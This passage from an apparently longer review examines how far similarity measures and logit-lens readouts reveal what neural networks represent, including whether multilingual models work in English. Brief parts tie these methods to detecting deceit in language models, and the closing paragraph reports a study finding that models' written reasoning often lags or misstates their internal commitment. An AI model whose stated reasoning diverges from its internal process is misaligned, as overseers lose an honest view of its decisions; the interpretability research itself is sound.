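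*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with model stitching in image networks. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection and check whether the combination still works. The paper concludes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. It also reports that the two methods could disagree considerably on test images generated so that the first network would represent them the same way as the originals.

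All of these tests compare networks by their activations for a whole set of inputs. None checks whether the cosine similarity between two directions in one model shows that both represent the same concept, which is the inference researchers make about deceit. Testing that would require a network in which someone already knows which directions represent which concepts.

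## Experiments on networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a large language model uses, so researchers cannot check a similarity score against one. But they can train small networks on data that they control. For example, if only the position of a single dot indicates an image's category, a network that classifies the images correctly must be using the dot, and its accuracy will fall to chance when researchers remove the dot. They can then compute a similarity score and check whether the score alone would have led them to the right conclusion.

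These experiments have found that networks that use different features can score as high on similarity as networks that use the same ones, and that networks that compute the same thing can score lower than networks that don't.

### High scores from different features

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies of the first kind of error. In the simplest, which involves no training, two systems receive points on a plane that stand for animals and inanimate objects. The similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other. Dujmović and colleagues drew 50 points around each of two centres and correlated the two systems' similarity matrices, then did the same with a second pair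 of centres.

| Test set | Centres | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Dogs and aeroplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

On the first test set, both systems put birds close to other birds and far from bicycles, so their matrices correlated strongly. On the second, dogs and aeroplanes lay in the same direction from the origin, so the system that uses angles could not separate them. The correlation was low, although neither system had changed.

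Dujmović and colleagues call the strong correlation a **mimic effect**. Two systems that transform their inputs in very different ways have similar geometries because the properties they respond to happen to occur together in the test set. They call the drop in the correlation a **modulation effect**, in which the score for the same two systems depends on which inputs the researcher chooses.

To produce a mimic effect, a confound must predict the category, as an ordinary confound does, and also reproduce which categories are close to each other. Dujmović and colleagues call this a second-order confound. For example, if the test set contains glossy balloons, light bulbs and dogs, a system that responds only to shininess and one that responds only to shape will each put the balloons near the light bulbs and the dogs far from both.

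The second study showed the same effects in trained networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, to sort photographs into ten categories, and measured the distance between its activations for each pair of categories. They then searched for ten positions in the image whose distances from one another correlated with these measurements at over 0.90. They assigned one position to each category and added a pixel there to every training image in that category. If the first network's activations for cats and dogs were close together, the cat pixel was also near the dog pixel. They trained a second network on these altered images, and further networks on images in which the distances between pixels were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the first network's distances.

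The normal network ignored the pixels. The other networks relied on them, since they classified the images perfectly with the pixels and little better than chance without them. On test images with pixels, the network whose pixel positions followed the normal network's geometry had an RSA score with it about as high as the score between two normal networks. The networks with other pixel arrangements had much lower scores. On images without pixels, all the networks that relied on pixels had low scores with the normal network.

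Dujmović and colleagues address the possibility that the networks had learned similar representations and differed only in their final classifiers. They argue that this wouldn't explain why the score depended on where the pixels were. Their argument is good, but two details of the design may have helped raise the score. All the networks started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, and may have kept some ordinary visual features. The scores also came from only 50 images, chosen as the most typical of their categories, which gives the distances between categories more weight in the score.

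The third study removed the first problem by training the altered networks from scratch. It compared them with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques viewing 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, such as faces, boats and chairs. A network is hard to train on a single pixel with so few images, so Dujmović and colleagues used a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. When the positions of the patches followed the geometry of the macaques' brain activity, a network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a normal network did. Other arrangements again produced lower scores.

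The macaques never saw the patches. When the patch networks received the same unaltered images as the macaques, their scores were low, so researchers who showed both systems the same images would not have mistaken these networks for good models of the brain. Ordinary studies are at risk from confounds already in the photographs, such as texture. Critics could also say that natural confounds are unlikely to match the brain's geometry as closely as the patches did, since the experimenters copied that geometry from the recordings.

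The fourth study answers that second criticism. It used 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artificial objects, including the 92 test images that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used to compare human and macaque brains. This time Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without looking at any brain data. They followed the hierarchy of the categories, placing the pixels for animate things closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched the human inferior temporal cortex as closely as networks trained on the photographs alone did. Placing the pixels at random gave a significantly lower score.

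Any feature that follows the hierarchy could therefore produce a match as good as a normal network's. Colour and texture could be such features, because cats and dogs resemble each other in these as well as in shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences about mechanism are "not just possible but also probable". This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, as they acknowledge that they haven't shown that a confound of this kind explains any published result.

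The same thing could happen in a comparison of language models. If the worst lies in a set of test prompts also involve the largest sums of money, a model that tracks the money could have the same geometry as a model that tracks deceit. Someone who believes that similarity determines content would have to say that the two models share a concept on these prompts but stop sharing it when the researcher switches to lies about birthday presents.

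### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

The correction that lowered the CKA of Cui and colleagues' two ruined image networks from 0.99 to 0.43 is a simple regression on the similarities of the inputs. Let $K$ be a network's similarity matrix and $K^0$ the similarity matrix of the raw inputs. The corrected matrix is

$$K'=K-\alpha K^0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\langle K,K^0\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

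where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. This removes the part of $K$ that is proportional to $K^0$. Comparing the corrected matrices of two networks by CKA gives deconfounded CKA, and the same correction works for RSA.

The ruined networks still scored 0.43, which is hard to interpret. Both were noisy versions of the same trained network, so some real similarity may have survived. The test used only 20 images, which may also have raised the score.

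Cui and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. All of them should have learned similar low-level features, such as edges. For a baseline, they made 50 random networks, either by adding strong noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling those weights, and compared the random networks with one another. They counted how many of the 50 CIFAR-10 networks were significantly more similar to the ImageNet network than the random networks were to one another. Each cell in the table gives the result for the noise baseline first and the shuffled baseline second.

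| Block of layers | CKA | Deconfounded CKA | RSA | Deconfounded RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 18%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 5–8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, at most 4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The correction helped a lot in the early layers but hardly at all in the last four blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really are different, because the two sets of photographs contain different categories. They also acknowledge that a simple subtraction may not work there, since deep layers transform the input in ways that a linear regression cannot undo. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities worked better in deep blocks, but it discards everything the earlier layers computed. These limits matter for research on concepts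 such as deceit, which usually focuses on middle or late layers.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences. They expected the fine-tuned model to resemble the original less when the language was less like English. The rank correlation with language similarity was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for deconfounded CKA. The improvement is large, but the test covered only four languages, and the expectation is debatable because the original model had already learned from many languages. Deconfounding made almost no difference in predicting which image networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted photographs; it raised the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

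Deconfounded CKA also wouldn't prevent the mimic effects that Dujmović and colleagues produced. One extra pixel barely changes how similar two photographs are, so subtracting that similarity would leave nearly all of the pixel's influence on the network. The regression may also subtract real similarity between two networks if both have learned to preserve some property of the input because it is useful.

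### Equal roles and unequal strength

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied why similarity scores miss features that a network has learned. Their simplest network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and produced two outputs, each determined by one feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were independent, and the network learned to compute both perfectly on new data. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for about ten times as much of the variance as the hard one.

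This imbalance strongly affects CKA and RSA. If these two features were the only things that varied in the layer, the network's CKA would be 0.995 with a network that represented only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represented only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found much the same pattern in real networks in their 2025 follow-up. As measured by RSA, networks that had learned both tasks were very similar to networks that had learned the easy one and very different from networks that had learned the hard one.

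Part of the reason is the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and when they later learn a hard one, the easy feature's share of the variance keeps growing. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two but didn't close it.

The other part of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for X without Y and Y without X. No linear map turns the intermediate activations of one method into those of the other. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the relevant inputs as part of the hard feature, and also trained the network on that feature first, the gap disappeared. But they could do this only because they knew which inputs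 mattered.

Other properties had similar effects. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers trained to give several answers in a row, the features behind earlier answers were generally stronger. Near the output, features with many possible values were stronger than features with two.

The direction of the bias isn't always predictable. Standard convolutional image networks represented colour most strongly, and colour was the easiest feature to learn. ResNets, which have connections that carry a layer's input past that layer, represented shape most strongly, although it was the hardest to learn. When the pictures contained several objects, ResNets favoured colour and texture instead. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had a slight bias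 towards the hard feature. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that hard features are always represented weakly.

The difference-of-means directions were much more reliable in these experiments. Lampinen and colleagues computed one for each feature in the simple network. Adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test input, and did not affect the other answer unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change. This fits the variances, since a tenth of the variance means the two averages are about a third as far apart.

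So each direction tracked its feature, and the network used it. But the experimenters already knew which two sets of inputs to subtract. Someone who looked only at the two largest principal components would have found the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues deleted all but those two components, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. Its answers to the hard ones improved only when they kept at least four components. A search through a language model's largest components could likewise miss something important that the model represents weakly.

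The follow-up describes a consequence for brain research. Neuroscientists often treat the agreement between two people's brains as a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach. But networks trained on hard tasks can resemble networks trained on easy tasks more than they resemble one another, so a model could reach this ceiling without being able to do the task.

### A computation in code

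Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how much representation and computation can differ. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. If a bank sends two encrypted numbers to another company, the company can produce an encrypted version of their sum without learning either number or the sum. In a longer calculation, the computer holds an encrypted state at every step, and anyone with the key could decrypt it to get the state that the ordinary calculation would have reached.

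A system that worked this way would compute the same thing as its unencrypted counterpart. But RSA would find no useful resemblance between them, and a linear probe would fail to read features the system was using. Such a system is a counterexample to the idea that a system must have a readable representation of whatever it computes with.

The homomorphic encryption example is weak evidence about real networks, since nobody has found one that trained itself to encrypt its activations. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits on efficiency may push brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats. They suggest this as one possible reason why separate systems often have similar representations. Less encouragingly, the systems may also score as similar mainly because they share the easiest features, which dominate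 the scores.

### Rearranging the neurons

Similarity scores can also stay the same when the organisation of a network changes. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For 20 of them, an extra term in the training objective made the activity of neurons that preferred the same digit more similar. This turned neurons that each responded to several digits into groups of specialised neurons. Accuracy was about 98% in both conditions.

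| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

All the scores measure similarity to ordinary networks. By the first three measures, a network with specialists was as similar to an ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other.

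Bertram and colleagues propose adding a fourth measure, which compares distances between neurons instead of distances between inputs. Each neuron is described by its responses to all the inputs. Since no neuron in one network has a known partner in the other, Gromov–Wasserstein distance uses the matching that best preserves the distances between neurons. A population of neurons that forms separate clusters can match another clustered population well, but not a smooth one.

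The ordinary networks also did somewhat better on strongly blurred digits, getting 31.8% right compared with 28.2% for the specialists. In the specialists, the sets of neurons used for different digits were more separate, and neurons with the same preferred digit were more strongly connected. Bertram and colleagues describe the internal architectures as "fundamentally different", but some of these differences are small. One measure of how widely each decision drew on the neurons fell by only about 3%, and the difference in accuracy wasn't significant at any single level of strong blur.

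When Bertram and colleagues made the extra training term five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, so the older measures did detect some of the difference. The Gromov–Wasserstein score changed much more, but the extra term was designed to change how the neurons cluster, which is what that score measures. The term also made individual neurons more selective, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changes caused the differences in behaviour.

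Bertram and colleagues found similar results in recordings from the mouse retina. They compared the geometry of about 100 neurons with that of the whole sample of 1,139. Neurons spread across the full range of response types had an RSA score of 0.89. Neurons taken from ten tight groups scored 0.95, although they covered less of that range. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model contains all the kinds of neuron that a brain area has.

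*Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) found a similar insensitivity in simulated brain areas. The simulation varied how similarly two areas responded to the stimulus properties that the researchers had described, and how much both areas responded to properties missing from that description. The RSA scores stayed flat in both cases.

### What defenders say

Bertram and colleagues accept one defence of these measures, which is that they "were never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence". They cite Sarah Harvey and colleagues, who showed that CKA, CCA and Procrustes all measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree. On this view, the digit networks' high scores were correct, because a later layer could read the same information from either network. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen add that it is useful to ignore how information is spread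 over individual neurons, because a later brain area may need only the geometry.

This is a fair defence of the measures, and Dujmović and colleagues also say that they are not criticising RSA itself. But it is a weaker defence of how researchers have used RSA. They quote a study by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues that matched a network's geometry to human brain activity and drew a conclusion about mechanism, that the brain's visual hierarchy arises from the demands of categorising objects. Even a claim limited to geometry has to name the test set, because the modulation effect can change the result.

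Yamins and Nayebi defend the wider practice of comparing networks with brains. They note that networks that perform better on a task also tend to predict brain activity better, and that early, middle and late layers tend to match brain areas in the same order. A network's many dimensions wouldn't explain this ordering. They argue that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, the choice of measure matters little.

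None of these experiments refutes that argument. The pixel networks solved a much easier task than recognising objects, and handwritten digits are easy too. Also, the argument is only that two networks known to solve the same hard task will be similar. Researchers who use RSA to study a brain or a language model usually reason in the opposite direction, from a high score to a shared solution. The pixel networks show that this inference can fail. Braun and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for linear networks, where RSA reliably reflects shared function only if something forces each network to have a unique similarity matrix.

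### Proposed remedies

Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on a wider variety of inputs. This would expose a mimic effect if one property occurs without the other in any of the new test sets, but not if the two always occur together, as shape and texture tend to in photographs. Nobody knows how many test sets are enough. A more efficient approach is to use what Tal Golan and colleagues call controversial stimuli, inputs chosen because two models make different predictions about them. But the researcher must already have thought of the right rival explanation. For deceit, a researcher could write prompts in which lies harm nobody and honest statements harm someone badly. These would distinguish deceit from conflicts of interest, but not from a third property that nobody had considered.

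Statistical corrections have the same limitation, because a researcher can only subtract a confound after identifying and measuring it. Holding back part of the data for testing doesn't help if the confound is in every part. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes unknown confounds from complex inputs such as photographs. They consider RSA safer when researchers start with a specific hypothesis, such as that an area responds only to brightness, write down the similarity matrix it predicts, and then compare the data with that matrix. The hypothesis then has a clear meaning, although a different hypothesis might still predict nearly the same matrix.

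They also suggest combining RSA with other measures, such as CKA and CCA. This protects against the quirks of a single formula, but if the confound is in the inputs, all the measures may give the same wrong answer. Lampinen and colleagues found that switching from Euclidean to cosine distance made little difference to their results. Ignoring variance would give noise as much weight as the features that the network uses. Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures something that the others miss, but Bertram and colleagues have not yet tested whether it can identify differences between circuits that someone already understands.

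Interventions provide stronger evidence than any of these measures, but Lampinen and colleagues warn that they don't solve the whole problem. Researchers usually choose what to change by running a regression or looking at the largest components, so they may never test a feature that those methods miss. A strong push along one direction can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour, so researchers may wrongly conclude that there is only one. Lampinen and colleagues mainly recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers can see what the known features don't explain. This is easy for a network with two outputs, but a language model can produce so many different outputs that researchers can only examine a small sample.

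## The logit lens and the tuned lens

In experiments on small networks, researchers know what each direction stands for because they designed the data. Language models have one set of labeled directions, the unembedding vectors, which turn the final activation into a score for each token. The vector for "flower" is by construction the direction that raises the score of "flower". The logit lens compares activations from earlier layers with these vectors.

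### A similarity score for every token

Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream vector after layer $\ell$ at one token position, $L$ for the last layer and $w_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$. The model's score for $t$, called its logit, is

$$z_t=w_t\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation step, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final vector is any earlier vector plus whatever the later layers add:

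$$h_L=h_\ell+u_{\ell+1}+\dots+u_L$$

The logit lens sets all additions from later layers to zero and scores each token $t$ as $w_t\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens and tried it on a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The readings from the earliest layers were nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice was usually among the top candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor" and, in later layers, the correct "oregressive".

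The logit lens is a similarity measurement, because a dot product is a cosine multiplied by two lengths:

$$w_t\cdot h=\|w_t\|\,\|h\|\cos(w_t,h)$$

The length of $h$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect their order, but the length of $w_t$ can. For example, if the activation is (2, 1) and we ignore normalisation, a token with the vector (1, 0) scores 2 and has a cosine of 0.89 with the activation. A token with the vector (3, −3) scores 3 but has a cosine of only 0.32. The lens ranks the second token first, and if these were the only two tokens, it would give the second a probability of 73%.

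In practice, token vectors differ less in length than this. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found that the largest Llama-2 model's token vectors have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Even so, a token whose vector is one standard deviation longer than average, with a cosine of 0.15, gets a higher logit than one whose vector is one standard deviation shorter than average, with a cosine of 0.20.

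Softmax also turns small differences in angle into large differences in probability. Normalised activations in this model have a length of about 90, so a token whose unembedding vector is of average length has a logit of about 137 times its cosine with the activation. If two such tokens differ in cosine by 0.03, the closer one gets about 60 times the probability of the other. One token can therefore get most of the probability even when the activation is almost as close in angle to another.

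Any part of an activation at right angles to all the token vectors has no effect on the ranking. If a third coordinate is zero for every token, the activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) rank all tokens identically, although later layers may use the 50. Llama-2's token vectors span every dimension, but half of their variance is in a quarter of the principal components. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely activations align with the token vectors, on a scale where a typical token vector would score 100%. In the largest model, the activations stayed at around 20% for the first 70 of 80 layers and then rose to 30%, so most of what a middle layer contains has little to do with the next token.

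### Coordinates that change between layers

At the last layer, the model itself computes the dot product with the token vectors, so we don't have to choose a similarity measure. Using the logit lens at earlier layers assumes that the model already stores a concept along the same direction as at the last layer. nostalgebraist pointed out that this could easily have been false. If each layer began by rotating the whole vector, and the rest of the network compensated for the rotation, the model would make the same predictions but the lens would return nonsense.

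The assumption should hold roughly, for two reasons. A layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so leaving most of the vector unchanged is easy to learn. Weight decay also favours many small changes over one large one. But nothing requires the coordinates to stay fixed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding matrix, and the others can store a concept along any direction that is useful for the next computation. Gangloff followed directions from layer to layer and found that they lost their similarity over about ten layers, which suggests that such drift is common.

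Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, documented several failures:

- On a passage they gave to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.
- In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.
- In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens whatever the text was.

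They measured the third problem by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing the result with the average of the model's real predictions. A lens could be wrong about individual texts and still match the model's average. The divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while identical averages would give 0. For comparison, the divergence between the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size was 0.0068 bits. A token that ranks high in a middle layer may therefore rank high there for almost any input. As with cosines, the remedy is to compare the reading with readings from unrelated texts.

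### Learning a translation for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a replacement, first passes the activation through a trained map:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for the change in coordinates. The model itself stays fixed. Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones:

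$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}})\big]$$

The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, and maps trained on a base model worked on a chatbot fine-tuned from it.

The objection is that this training rewards the lens for predicting what later layers will compute. Suppose an activation contains the concept of a flower and the fact that the answer should be in Chinese. Later layers will combine the two into 花, the Chinese word for flower. A trained map can use the first component to raise the scores of words for flowers and the second to raise the scores of Chinese words. The tuned lens then ranks 花 first at a layer where the model has not yet computed that word. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Wes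 Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The tuned lens tended to give the final answer and miss the step.

Belrose and colleagues have a partial defence. They train the lens to match the model's own predictions rather than the correct answers, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning information that the model lacks. They also identified the directions that most affect the lens's output and found that deleting them from the model's activations tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is good evidence that the lens relies on features that the model also uses. It doesn't answer the objection, though, because a lens that predicts what later layers will compute would also rely on the features that those layers use.

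The tuned lens is better for estimating how predictable the model's output already is at a given layer, while the logit lens, where it works, is better for finding intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens, a newer method from Gurnee and colleagues, estimates how small changes to an activation affect later outputs.

### Do multilingual models work in English?

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English, works in English when the task involves other languages. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of each word and of its translation directly from the lens.

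In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, and 花 became more probable only near the end. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when the task was to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The study avoided the tuned lens because training the lens would have "optimized away" the English stage.

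Because the activations align so weakly with any token vectors, Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. On this view, English is a pivot for meanings, not for words. They don't claim that the model translates its input into English, processes the English, and translates the result back.

A more modest explanation doesn't require any English in the activation. The vectors for "flower" and 花 probably share a component, since both words mean the same thing, and they may differ in length. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents the language, with English positive and Chinese negative. Let "flower" be (1.6, 0.8) and 花 be (1.2, −0.6). Both vectors make the same angle with the concept axis, but the English one is a third longer. The spread of vector lengths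 in Llama-2 allows a difference of this size.

| Activation | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Cosine with "flower" | Cosine with 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (4, −0.5) | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| (4, −1.5) | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The first activation has no language component, and "flower" gets five times the probability of 花. The second has a Chinese component and is closer in angle to 花, but "flower" is still more probable. An apparent switch from English to Chinese could therefore be a steady drift towards Chinese that changes the top word only once it offsets the greater length of the English vector.

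The number of tokens in a word also matters, because the lens can score only the first token, which may be a fragment with little meaning. All the Chinese words in Wendler and colleagues' study were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese token rose as early as that of the English one, while in the other languages the English token's probability rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that a lack of single-token words may make the detour through English more pronounced.

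### Swapping concepts and languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) replaced readouts with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave Llama-2-7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

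| Layer of the swap | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

Swapping the activation at layer 12 changes the output language, so the activation determines that language from about this layer on. In the same model, on the same kind of prompt, the logit lens gives English words the highest probability for much of the second half of the network. The activation therefore encodes the output language even when the lens's top token doesn't show it.

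Dumas and colleagues then tested whether the concept depends on a language. They averaged the activations for "book" over prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average at the French word for "lemon" in another prompt. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when they used a single source prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have blurred it. The probability also rose in several other models, including Aya 23, a model trained to be multilingual.

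This is strong evidence against the model having a separate concept for each input language. Because the swap changed the output, it is also evidence that the model uses these activations. But it doesn't rule out that the model uses English as a pivot. If the model converted every word into English internally, the activations for the five languages would also be nearly the same, and averaging them would help for the same reason.

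Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the pivot is real. They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the model produced the word. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, words such as prepositions and articles seldom did. In European languages, some of the apparent English words were spelled the same in the language being written, such as "water" in Dutch.

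The deflationary explanation could account for these percentages, but Schut and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the activations. They computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it while the model was writing in another. Directions from English sentences worked best, even better than directions from the language the model was writing in. If concepts were fully independent of language, all the directions should have worked about equally well.

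This is their best evidence, but it has another possible explanation. Each direction came from only about ten sentences, and a model that handles English better may produce less noisy activations for English sentences. A less noisy estimate of a neutral concept would also steer better. Measuring the split-half reliability of the directions in each language would show how much of the advantage is due to noise.

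### Later work on the working language

*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) argues the opposite, that models are "locally monolingual" and process a question in the language of the input. GPT and Gemini answered questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. This counts against the idea that translating into English always helps, but it is weak evidence about internal processing, because translation can lose information the model needs, whatever language it works in.

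Training data seems to affect logit lens readings. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of models' written reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese. The paper calls such readings suggestive, not causal. It also couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese, because the two share many characters.

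*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) checked lens readings against activation patching on the same prompts. When the target language was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of Latin-script tokens was about 0.50 up to layer 15 and reached 0.94 by layer 19. The probability of English function words such as "the" peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then rose to 0.97. The patching results mostly agreed with the lens readings, so the English stage is probably not just an artifact of the lens. The paper interprets this stage as a default towards English and other common Latin-script languages, which the model later overrides. But English was the starting language in these prompts, so some of the English in the middle layers may be left over from the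 input.

The most direct challenge comes from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, changing only the language of the sample, then applied both to identical activations from Qwen3.5-9B. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the top token at layer 26 was "London" with the first lens and 伦敦, the Chinese for London, with the second. Over 80 prompts, the lenses' top tokens differed 51% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer. On 39 of those prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the Chinese-fitted one.

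In Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on two sets of English texts, or two sets of Chinese texts, disagreed on 1% to 10% of prompts, while lenses fitted on different languages disagreed on 64% to 100%. The apparent working language therefore depended largely on the language of the fitting text. This shows that the language of the top token, by itself, is poor evidence of the language in which a model works. The result doesn't directly refute Wendler and colleagues, because the plain logit lens has no fitting text.

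He and colleagues also found the shared component that the deflationary explanation depends on. They broke every token's unembedding vector into a small number of learned features and calculated how much each feature contributed to a token's score. When the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens' scores in about 60% of cases in Ministral and 44% in Qwen. In the London example, one feature dominated the scores of both "London" and 伦敦. The two lenses' top tokens were often words for the same concept in different languages.

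### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to repeat the readings with all token vectors scaled to the same length, after subtracting each token's average score on unrelated text. If English no longer leads in the middle layers, its lead came from the vocabulary. If it still leads, the activations are closer to the English words, but activations for a language-neutral concept could be too.

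In a second test, researchers could estimate the component that separates English words from their Chinese translations, remove it from the middle layers, and ask the model to translate from French to Chinese. If the model works in English, removing this component should reduce its accuracy more than removing a component of the same size for an unrelated language.

English words with two meanings would help test whether a model translates through English words or through concepts. French and Chinese both have separate words for a metal spring and the season. When translating from French to Chinese, a model that passes through the English word "spring" should sometimes confuse the two, or at least give some probability to the wrong one, while a model that passes through a concept should not.

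Until someone runs such tests, the evidence best fits a middle position, in which models represent many simple concepts in a form that several languages share, and this form is biased towards English in models trained mostly on English. The experiments of Dumas and colleagues support the shared form much more firmly than any readout supports the bias towards English.

### How far different readouts agree

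Researchers have started to use the logit lens for claims about safety, which makes its reliability more important. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. They divided the reasoning of nine open models into steps and counted a model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. Internal commitment and the written text agreed on only 62% of steps. The mismatch was often because the model went on writing after the lens reading had stabilised.

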